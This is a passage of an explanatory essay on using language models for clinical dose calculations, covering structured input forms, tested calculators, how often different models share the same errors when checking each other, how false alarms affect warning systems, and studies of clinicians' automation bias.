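In *Rapid Design and Deployment of a Pediatric Antibiotic and Sepsis Calculator*, Webb (2025), a doctor, describes how he wrote WebbCalc, a calculator for children's doses, with a language model's help and put it online within nine days. A clinician enters the infection, the child's age and weight, and any allergies, and the calculator returns suitable antibiotics with their doses, volumes and length of treatment. It also covers fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure.

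Because the clinician fills in the form, the calculator avoids the errors that a language model makes when it reads a record. But the clinician can still enter the wrong weight, and the program's rules may be wrong. Webb's abstract cites about 800 page views from 500 visitors in a month as evidence of success, but it reports no tests of the doses. The project is good evidence that one doctor can now build such a tool in days, and it shows why testing, which takes longer, needs to come before release.

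### When constraints cause errors

Constraints can also make a model perform worse. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, the forced format kept the model from reading the document. The software required every reply to match the form from its first token, and a request to open the document didn't match, so the model could only fill in the fields. The developers fixed this by letting the model submit the form in a separate step after reading. Requiring a model to write code can also lower its accuracy. A small model from the French company Mistral scored 7.6 percentage points lower when it wrote programs than when it did the arithmetic itself, even with the formula and inputs supplied.

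A form can also force a false answer. The small model in the GPT-5.5 system was told to enter "false" for any yes-or-no criterion that was absent. One patient was taking atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, but the model entered "false" for high cholesterol, and the patient's heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. On a dosing form, the same rule could list a child as having no allergies when the child's record never mentions allergies. Such fields need a third option, "not recorded", which sends the question back to a person.

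Developers can find these design faults by testing. Unusual patients are a harder problem, since a calculator that gives no answer outside the cases it covers will give none for some children who need treatment. The library of 22 hand-written calculators in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* was right on all 440 cases it covered when it had the correct inputs, but it gave no answer for the other 660. Having the 32B model write programs for those 660 raised the overall score to 91.1%, slightly above the 90.5% the model achieved by writing programs for all 1,100 cases.

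A hospital could copy that arrangement if staff could see which route produced each number. A dose from a tested calculator might go ahead as usual, but a pharmacist would need to separately work out any dose that came from a program written on the spot. Inputs that the form would normally block could be handled in a similar way. If an unconscious child can't be weighed, the form should accept an estimate from a length tape and label it as an estimate. If a child is in a drug trial, a pharmacist should be able to authorise a dose above the usual range and record the reason. Limits without exceptions are best kept for values that no patient could have, such as a sodium of 1,794.

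### Calculations without a fixed formula

Much of this design works outside medicine. An engineer can require the source text to appear beside a component's voltage rating, and a shop can insert the day's takings directly from the till. Sethi and colleagues' tasks covered 16 kinds of internal company system, so their advice to explicitly report a failure applies well beyond hospitals.

Tested calculators are harder to apply to other problems because they depend on people repeating the same calculation. A hospital doses thousands of children by the same rule. An analyst who asks a model whether a shop should open a second branch has no standard formula, so the model has to decide which costs to include, what sales growth to assume and how many years to cover. It will probably write a program for that one question. This is close to the condition in which Qwen2.5-32B got 44.7% right, although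 the questions in that condition had a correct formula.

Unit checks also catch fewer errors in business calculations than in dosing. They would stop a program from adding rupees to kilograms, but they can't distinguish a growth rate of 0.5 from one of 0.05, because neither has a unit. Few business figures have limits as firm as those on a child's weight. The analyst can still ask the model to state its formula and assumptions before it calculates, and approve them before seeing a result that might make them look reasonable. Code can then do the arithmetic and rerun it with each assumption changed. If doubling the growth rate reverses the decision, the growth rate is the input to check against the shop's records.

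## Are a second model's errors independent of the first's?

Whoever uses a tested calculator must still choose the dosing rule and read the patient's record correctly. If a model does this, a hospital may want a second opinion, and the cheapest source is another model. A program can request one for every dose and hide the first model's answer from the second. Nurses on a busy ward almost never manage to check each other's doses this way. But the second opinion is worth little if both models tend to make the same errors.

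### What a second check can do differently

A second calculation can differ from the first in the model, the wording of the request, the method, the source of its data, and whether the checker has seen the first answer. Each difference removes a different cause of shared errors, as the 12 kg child's dose illustrates:

| Second check | Can expose | Will probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | A chance slip, such as 75 mL for 7.5 mL | A rule the model has learned wrongly |
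| Same model, asked in other words | A misreading of the request | A rule the model has learned wrongly |
| Another model | A false belief peculiar to the first model | A false belief common to both |
| Separate code, same inputs | Wrong arithmetic or a missing step | A recorded weight of 26.5 kg |
| Separate code with its own data | The wrong weight | A wrong rule in a reference book that both use |

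Comparing two models' answers catches errors more easily when the answers are numbers rather than yes-or-no verdicts. If two models give the wrong answers 75 mL and 16.6 mL, a program that compares them will still raise an alarm. An error gets past this comparison only if both models give the same wrong number.

### Asking the same model again

The five models that took Nusrat's test twice mostly failed the same questions again, but often with a different wrong number. The published counts show roughly how well a hospital would have done by comparing the two runs and flagging every difference:

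| Model | First answers that were wrong | Of these, flagged | Correct first answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 39 | 27 (69%) | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86 | 79 (92%) | 8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91 | 65 (71%) | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 141 | 117 (83%) | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 399 | 309 (77%) | 30% |

These detection rates are respectable for a check that takes so little effort. The remaining errors are ones a model makes the same way each time, so further repetition is unlikely to find many of them.

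*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses a course assignment in which 53 participants asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard questions, repeating each question 50 times. On science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

Participants wrote their own prompts, but GPT-4.1 still gave them mostly the same wrong answer on 28% of the science questions. Rewording a question evidently does little to correct this kind of error. Agreement between answers was a somewhat better sign of correctness on competition mathematics, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and two wrong answers are less likely to match. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the participants did not ask it to reason step by step, so the 48% can't be used to estimate how often current models are confidently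 wrong.

### Asking a different model

Suppose that two models get shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the questions wrong, and that *r* is the correlation between their errors. The joint-miss formula used earlier for pairs of nurses then becomes

P(both wrong) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. If each model got 1% of doses wrong, those correlations would have these effects:

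| Correlation | Doses both get wrong | Of 100 errors by the first model, the second also errs on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.42 | 1 in 235 | 43 |
| 0.80 | 1 in 125 | 80 |

When errors are rare, almost all the errors two models share come from the correlation between their errors. If both models are right 99% of the time and the correlation is 0.42, the second would also be wrong on about 43% of the first's errors. This is an extrapolation, since Chen's six models got between 13.5% and 26% of their questions wrong, and the correlation may be different for more accurate models.

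Nusrat's counts allow the same calculation for work closer to dosing. For four pairs of models from different developers, the correlation is between 0.34 and 0.46, compared with 0.44 to 0.68 between two runs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed 38 of the 600 questions and GPT-6 Luna failed 39. They had 19 failures in common, when two or three would be expected if their failures were independent. Luna had almost the same number, 20, in common with its own second run.

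Some of this correlation arises because some questions were hard and a few were faulty. Failures overlapped much less among the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 had nine failures in total, and the only question that two of them failed left a factor unstated. Nine failures are too few to estimate a correlation, but they are a reason to expect that strong models from different developers rarely make the same random mistake.

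A misconception shared by two models is more dangerous than a question both find hard, because it leads them to the same wrong number. Sonnet, for example, kept leaving the distance correction out of its radiotherapy calculations. Eighteen of its answers fit this omission and no other kind of error, as do 11 from Mistral Large 3, eight from DeepSeek V4 Pro and six from gpt-oss-120b. The four models come from different developers. If a hospital had used one of them to check another, the two would sometimes have agreed on too high a dose of radiation.

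Identical errors are common in multiple-choice tests too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard whose questions had three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models are more likely to match by chance when there are only a few options than when there are many possible doses, so these rates probably overstate how often they would agree on a wrong volume.

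Choosing a model from another developer is therefore sensible, but a less accurate second model can easily cancel the benefit of being different. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgments both from the models' answers and from probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

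Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. A hospital could ask each model, in separate requests, whether 180 mg is within the 12 kg child's limit and whether it exceeds the limit. A model that answers yes to both questions is wrong on one of them, and two models that do so are wrong on the same one. In the models' written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. A model that consistently applies a wrong rule doesn't contradict itself, so this test can't find the misconceptions that matter most.

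### Adding more models

Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For a panel of *k* models with average error correlation *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*). Here that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 2.6 independent votes. The study counted the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence, whereas calculations usually have firmer answers.

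Chen also found that correlations between pairs of models understate how often a large group fails together. All 67 models in one comparison failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. There was no multiple-choice science question that all the models failed. But when they had to answer 79 such questions without seeing the options, as they would when calculating a dose, all of them failed the same ten.

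The benefit of asking several models depends on how the hospital uses their answers. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote discards a correct answer when most of the models are wrong. If the hospital instead called a pharmacist whenever the models disagreed, one correct model would be enough to stop a wrong dose, although the pharmacist would get many more calls.

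### Showing the working or only the result

Everything so far concerns models that answer the same question separately. Many people instead show a second model the first one's work and ask whether it is right. Nusrat tested this in two forms, each with 150 correct calculations and 150 with one planted error (half as many for two of the models). In a worksheet check, the model saw a colleague's calculation step by step, much as a nurse does in a primed check. In a result check, it saw only the colleague's final number, so it had to redo the calculation to judge it.

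| Model | Worksheet: errors detected | Worksheet: false alarms | Result: errors detected | Result: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | 99–100% | 0–1% | 97–100% | 0–4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
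| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% |

The five strongest models were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with at most 4% false alarms in both forms. The nurses in the simulated trial did far worse, but their task was different.

The planted errors were mostly easy to see. More than half changed the result by over 20%. A simple rule that flagged any result outside the usual range, as a dose-range check does, would have caught 37% of the planted errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The inputs were always correct, so the experiment did not include errors like a wrong weight.

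Most of the weaker models raised more false alarms when they saw only the result than when they saw the worksheet, and the increase was statistically significant for four of them. Without the worksheet's correct steps to follow, they probably miscalculated and then counted the difference as the colleague's error.

But a worksheet can also cause a model to miss an error. Of the 44 planted errors where the colleague had left out a factor, GPT-6 Luna missed 11 when it saw the working and none when it saw only the result. Even two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, accepted both worksheets that used the wrong reference temperature, an error of 0.68%, but rejected the same two calculations when they saw only the results. This resembles the effect of priming on nurses. Each line of a worksheet can be correct even if a step is missing, and nothing on the page draws attention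 to the omission.

### One omitted correction

The main test included only one error in which the colleague had left out the distance correction. In the result check, four of the ten models given this error failed to catch it, so Nusrat built a further test around it. This test used 20 sets of patient and machine data. For each set, six models did the calculation themselves, checked a correct and an incorrect worksheet, and checked a correct and an incorrect result. The counts in the table are out of 20.

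| Model | Own calculation correct | Wrong worksheets caught | Wrong results caught | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

Sonnet made the same error it was supposed to find, never applying the correction in its own calculations. When it was given only a colleague's result to check, it passed every wrong one and rejected all but one of the right ones. The replacement it suggested was always the number without the correction. A hospital that followed its advice would have been worse off than with no check.

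Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own calculations but accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out, so it usually failed to check for a rule it could apply itself. Claude Opus 5.5 had a milder form of the same problem. It got all 20 of its own calculations right, but when checking it accepted six wrong results and flagged six correct ones. Five of those six false flags occurred because it left out the correction while recalculating.

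These counts show how a check can fail, but they don't measure how often that happens. Nusrat chose the error after seeing models miss it, and chose the three weaker models because their success on this type of calculation varied. All 20 cases are versions of a single problem. In the main test, Sonnet caught all 44 omitted factors when it saw a worksheet, so it had trouble with this correction, not with omissions in general.

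The table suggests that a second model would be more useful if it calculated without seeing the colleague's number and code compared the two. Opus's own calculations would have exposed all 20 wrong results and contradicted none of the correct ones. Luna's would also have exposed all 20, but would have contradicted three correct ones. The change would not have helped Sonnet, whose own calculations agreed with every wrong result.

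Nusrat simulated this comparison on the correct results in the main test. False alarms would have fallen sharply for DeepSeek V4 Pro (from 36% to 21%) and Mistral Large 3 (from 85% to 19%), but the other five weaker models would have raised about as many as before. Hiding the first answer keeps a capable model from being led by it, but can't correct a model's own bad calculations.

### Sixty prescriptions for children

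Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, tested checking on children's medicines directly. They wrote 60 cases, 30 of them free of errors. The others each contained one error: a wrong dose in 12, a wrong frequency in eight and a wrong drug in ten. In August 2025, they asked four chatbots, in English and in Arabic, whether each case contained a medication error. These are the English results:

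| Chatbot | Errors found (of 30) | Correct prescriptions flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 6 |

The detection rates are good, especially since many of the errors were wrong choices that no arithmetic check would find. But the four chatbots also flagged 20% to 37% of the correct prescriptions. They are all now more than a year old, and the cases were tidy, with complete information and at most one error each.

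All four chatbots were right in both languages on 23 of the 60 cases. If the eight sets of answers had been independent, all eight would have been right on only about nine. The chatbots therefore tended to succeed and fail on the same cases, although Abu-Farha and colleagues take the 23 as a sign of limited agreement. One reason for the overlap may be that Copilot had moved to GPT-5 that same month, so two of the four chatbots may have been running the same model. A hospital that buys two products to get independent checks should find out which model each one uses.

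The three cases with the fewest right answers were all correct prescriptions. Only one of eight answers accepted a four-month course of four drugs for a 13-year-old with tuberculosis. Treatment usually takes six months, so the chatbots may have shared an outdated or oversimplified rule. The other two cases, both antibiotic prescriptions, got two and three right answers out of eight. A majority vote would have rejected all three prescriptions. The answer key may also have been wrong in some of these cases, since only one specialist had reviewed each. Someone needs to check the reference book when several models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

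### A separate method with separate data

Radiotherapy guidance sets a stricter standard of independence than a second model usually meets. According to Nusrat, two reports by American medical physicists, TG-114 and TG-219, recommend a second calculation that uses its own algorithm and data. TG-114 recommends this check before treatment for every calculation of how long to run the beam, and the check includes verifying the inputs. By that standard, neither the worksheet check nor the result check is independent, because the model receives the same inputs as the colleague and does not verify them.

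Writing the code twice can also miss errors in the specification. The two programs behind Nusrat's answer key agreed almost perfectly, but both followed a specification whose rule for shielding treatment rooms differed from the one in the official report. In two published examples, the rule made the barrier 1.3% too thin. Nusrat discovered the difference only by reading the official report after the models had been tested.

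For the 12 kg child, a check based on the principle in the radiotherapy guidance would not need a second language model. The first system might read the weight and the order from the record and scan the bottle's barcode. The second would take the weight directly from a scale that sends kilograms, and the strength from the printed label, which was correct on twelve batches of paracetamol that had the wrong barcodes. Its dosing rule would come from a table that a different pharmacist had prepared from the reference book. If the record wrongly gave the weight as 26.5 kg, the first system would calculate 16.6 mL and the second 7.5 mL, and the difference would stop the dose. Two language models reading the same record would probably both calculate 16.6 mL.

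An independent check takes more work than sending the same question to another company's model, and some information has only one source. If a prescriber wrongly records that a child has no allergies, a second program has no other source to check, so someone has to ask the parents.

Software can easily avoid some of the causes of failed double checks on wards. A program can withhold the first answer from the second model every time. A model that receives only the child's details can't do less work because someone else is also checking, as the early-career nurses did in the randomised trial, and it does the same work for the thousandth dose of the day as for the first.

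Shared errors are harder to remove. In Nusrat's test, the correlations between different models were 0.34 to 0.46, not far below the illustrative 0.49 for pairs of nurses, and loafing may explain part of the nurses' figure. A blind calculation by a strong model from another developer should catch most chance slips, including misplaced decimal points, because the two models will seldom make the same slip on the same dose. To catch a wrong rule or a wrong weight, the second calculation needs a different source for that item, whether a person or a model does it.

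Before a hospital relies on the check, it can measure the remaining risk by giving both models the same cases with known answers and counting how often they give the same wrong number. This count matters more than how often each model is wrong. The cases should include calculations where both models are likely to make the same assumption, such as doses from the stronger paracetamol liquid, which both might mistake for the weaker one.

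## Would people heed the warnings?

When two calculations disagree, or a result falls outside its expected range, somebody has to decide which number to use. Doctors override most hospital dose warnings, often with good reason, and the San Francisco overdose happened even though the software had correctly warned both the doctor and the pharmacist. Warnings about a language model's numbers will do better only if more of them are right and staff can tell which ones are right.

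### Finding a usable range

Dose limits for children come from published guides that specialists have compiled over many years. Most other calculations have no such guides. An engineer may know only that a pump can't be more than 100% efficient, and a shopkeeper may have only last month's sales to compare against.

A narrower range catches more errors. Suppose correct results lie between *L* and *U*. A result that is wrong by a factor of *k* is certain to fall outside this range only if *k* is greater than *U*/*L*. Limits of 10 and 15 mg per kilogram for a paracetamol dose have a ratio of 1.5, so they catch every tenfold error. A range that ignored weight would have to cover both babies and older children, so some tenfold errors would pass. Dividing by a suitable quantity can narrow a range outside medicine too. For example, a shop's monthly sales may vary widely over a year while its sales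 per customer hardly change.

Nusrat's range rule did not use that step. It caught 37% of the planted errors (uncertainty range 30% to 46%) at a false-alarm rate of 5%. For each type and level of medical physics calculation, a program generated 2,000 correct answers, and the rule flagged any result outside the middle 95% of them. Most of the planted errors were large, but correct answers varied so much from case to case that most wrong ones still fell within the range. The distance correction that Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept leaving out changes the result by only a few per cent, so a result without it would pass almost any range check of this kind.

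Where nobody has published a range, people can fall back on physical limits, past values or a rough estimate. Physical limits cause no false alarms, but they catch only absurd results. Past values work well for quantities that hardly change. One fixed answer would have been close enough to pass 29% of Nusrat's hardest beam calibration questions, but at most 8% of the questions at any other combination of type and level. Business figures are less steady, so sales 30% above last year's could be an error or a good year.

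A rough estimate needs no stored data. For the 12 kg child, 15 mg/kg × 12 kg is about 200 mg, and the liquid contains about 25 mg per mL, so the volume should be about 8 mL. This estimate is enough to reject 75 mL, but not the 6.25 mL that results from using an outdated weight of 10 kg.

### How many alarms would be real

The five strongest models in Nusrat's test were far better checkers than the range, but errors would be much rarer in practice than in that test.

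Take those models' lowest detection rate, 97%, and their highest false-alarm rate, 4%, and suppose that such a check goes through 10,000 calculations, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 97 of the wrong results and 396 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 20% of its alarms are real. If only ten of the 10,000 are wrong, it raises about ten real alarms and 400 false ones, and about 2% are real. The table shows what happens when the check improves:

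| Check | Real alarms, 1% wrong | False alarms, 1% wrong | Share real, 1% wrong | Share real, 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range only (37% detection, 5% false alarms) | 37 | 495 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Strong model (97%, 4%) | 97 | 396 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Perfect detection (100%, 4%) | 100 | 396 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Half the false alarms (97%, 2%) | 97 | 198 | 33% | 4.6% |
| A quarter of the false alarms (97%, 1%) | 97 | 99 | 49% | 8.9% |
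| Very few false alarms (97%, 0.1%) | 97 | 10 | 91% | 49% |

Reducing false alarms helps most. With the symbols used earlier, the number of real alarms for every false one is

(*d* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

Raising detection from 97% to 100% multiplies the ratio of real to false alarms by only 1.03, whereas halving the false-alarm rate doubles it. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the error rate. Perfect detection would still be worth having because it would catch three more errors in every 10,000 calculations, but it would barely make the alarms more believable.

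Showing that a false-alarm rate is this low takes a lot of testing. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on Nusrat's 150 correct results, but a model with a true rate of 2.4% could plausibly have done the same. With that false-alarm rate and the lowest plausible detection rate, only 28% of the model's alarms would be real if 1% of calculations were wrong. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital would need about 3,000 correct results in a row without a false alarm.

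### Corrections that introduce errors

A false alarm can do harm as well as waste time, because a model that rejects a number also suggests a replacement. In Nusrat's result checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms, GPT-6 Luna 18 and gpt-oss-120b 37, all with wrong replacements. Some correct alarms also came with wrong replacements. Sonnet rejected 148 of the 150 planted errors but gave the right value for only 125.

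If a hospital had 10,000 results with 100 errors and let Sonnet overwrite every number it rejected, Sonnet would correct about 83 of the errors but replace about 1,056 correct results with wrong ones. The hospital would then have more than ten times as many errors as before.

Automatic correction would be much safer with GPT-6.1 Sol, which gave the right value for 144 of the 150 planted errors. At that rate it would correct 96 of the 100 errors. But a false-alarm rate of 1% would make up to 99 correct results wrong, which would cancel the gain. The test can't rule out a rate that high, so a checker should be able to block a number but not change it.

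### Settling disagreements before calling anyone

Software can keep most false alarms away from staff. When a check flags a number, tested code first repeats the calculation. If this shows that the alarm was false, the software closes it and logs it. A pharmacist sees only the remaining cases, with each input shown beside the text it came from in the patient's record.

Suppose the repeat calculation clears 95% of the false alarms but also clears 5% of the real ones. The pharmacist would then see about 112 of the original 493 alarms, and 92 of those (82%) would be real, but five errors would go through unseen.

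That number could easily be much higher, because a repeat calculation repeats any mistake in its inputs. In San Francisco, recalculating would have given 38.5 tablets again, since the original arithmetic was right and the doctor had overlooked the unit. If half of the 97 real alarms came from wrong inputs or wrong rules, the software would close at least 48 of them.

Asking a model to repeat the calculation has the same weakness. In Nusrat's test of the omitted distance correction, Sonnet would have overruled every correct alarm, because its own calculations left the correction out too.

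Whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how much more attention people pay to the alarms that remain. Let *w* be the share of real alarms that the software wrongly closes, *h*₀ the share of real alarms that staff act on when they see every alarm, and *h*₁ the share they act on when they see only the unresolved ones. The extra step stops more errors if

(1 − *w*) × *h*₁ > *h*₀.

Suppose staff acted on 60% of real alarms before the change and 80% of those they still saw afterwards. The software could then close up to a quarter of the real alarms before the hospital was worse off. These response rates are invented, and there is limited evidence that people respond better to more accurate warnings, though the results from Phoenix suggest they do.

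The risk is much smaller if the software may close an alarm only when the models disagree purely about arithmetic. If both models have to fill in the form described earlier, code can compare their inputs field by field. Suppose the second model calculates 75 mL for the 12 kg child from the same weight, dose and strength as the first. The code gets 7.5 mL and closes the alarm. If the second model instead gets 16.6 mL because it found a weight of 26.5 kg, the weight fields differ, and the pharmacist sees both weights with their dates. A dose outside the usual range also goes to the pharmacist, even if the arithmetic is right.

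This rule sends more false alarms to staff, because a checker that misreads the record also produces a mismatch. It also misses errors that both models copy from the same record. The hospital can test the rule by having a pharmacist review a random sample of closed alarms. If a sample of 60 contains no real errors, probably fewer than 5% of all closed alarms contain one.

### Tiered warnings in Nairobi

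Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tiered its warnings differently, by how serious the problem is. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed each visit in the background and returned a colour. Green meant no concern, yellow showed a bell that the clinician could ignore, and red opened a message that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

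The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The effect grew after managers began encouraging staff to use the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. The researchers work for the county government, Penda and OpenAI, and the last two had an interest in a good result.

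The clinicians did not ignore the red warnings, even though 45% of visits produced one at first and 35% did by the end. One likely reason is that errors were so common. The published figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in about 55% of visits. At that rate, if a check caught 97% of errors and wrongly flagged 4% of correct treatments, about 97% of its warnings would be right. Errors are rare in a strong model's arithmetic, so a hospital that checks it can't expect staff to tolerate nearly as many warnings.

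Timing also mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finished filling in a field. An earlier version gave advice only on request. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, and Korom and colleagues found many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct advice.

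### Do people catch a model's wrong numbers?

The pharmacist who receives an unresolved case may still trust the wrong number. The tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. Recent experiments have measured it in doctors, though none used dose calculations.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of wrong numbers. Twenty radiology residents, who are doctors training as specialists, assessed written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with a percentage that the residents believed was an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. At random, they saw either a sensible figure or one 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Overall, they chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases with a sensible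 figure and 67.3% with a wrong one.

Nearly all of the drop came from the less experienced residents. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. They also rated their confidence in the wrong figures at 3 out of 5, while the advanced residents rated it at 1.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect, and experience gave less protection. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows accuracy in both experiments, although one scored the choice of next step and the other the rating of the image:

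| Readers | Correct AI figure or rating | Wrong AI figure or rating |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The residents read a written description of each image, so an experienced doctor could easily see that a low risk didn't fit the report. Mammograms leave more room for doubt. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which probably made them more trusting. Staff using a model that errs once in 1,000 calculations would see far more correct answers than that before the first wrong one, so in that respect the mammogram experiment is closer to what a hospital should expect.

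Neither experiment perfectly isolates the effect of a wrong number. The residents also saw a written interpretation that matched the wrong figure. No group worked without AI advice, so part of the gap may come from correct figures helping the residents rather than wrong ones misleading them.

Doctors trained to question AI output can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the advice for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage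 points (uncertainty range 8.3 to 19.7).

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice the average across all cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

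People can check a dose by arithmetic, which they can't do with a cancer risk, so they might catch more wrong doses if they do the calculation. In the simulation described earlier, two-thirds of nurse pairs missed a wrong weight-based dose even with a double check. Nusrat also cites one institution's incident records, in which physicists reviewing radiotherapy plans before treatment missed most of the errors they could have detected.

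### Showing the working and the sources

A clearer layout helps people find errors in a model's working. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 American undergraduates ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some students saw the working as ordinary text, while others saw it one step at a time with the numbers colour-coded, as lines of simple code, or as a diagram linking each quantity to the next.

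| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Colour-coded steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything without reading it would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The first column is therefore weak evidence of how people would do when errors are rare. The second is better evidence, because guessing rarely identifies the step with the error. The paper gives an identical test result for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time taken, which is almost certainly a copying error, so its statistics need some caution. No group saw only the answers, so the experiment supports showing clear working rather than unclear working, but it didn't test whether showing working is better than showing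 only the answer.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

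Citations had a similar effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Doctors risked being misled in the 48 decisions where they had been right and the model was wrong. They kept 23 of 25 right answers when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support in a source because they already found the model's answer convincing.

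A dosing form that accurately quotes an outdated weight could still mislead a pharmacist. The pharmacist needs to see any other weights in the record, with their dates, as well as the text the model quoted.

### Asking for the person's own estimate first

Chanda and colleagues had doctors answer before seeing the model's advice. When the model was wrong, the doctors still gave up about a third of their right answers, so recording an answer first evidently doesn't stop people from abandoning it.

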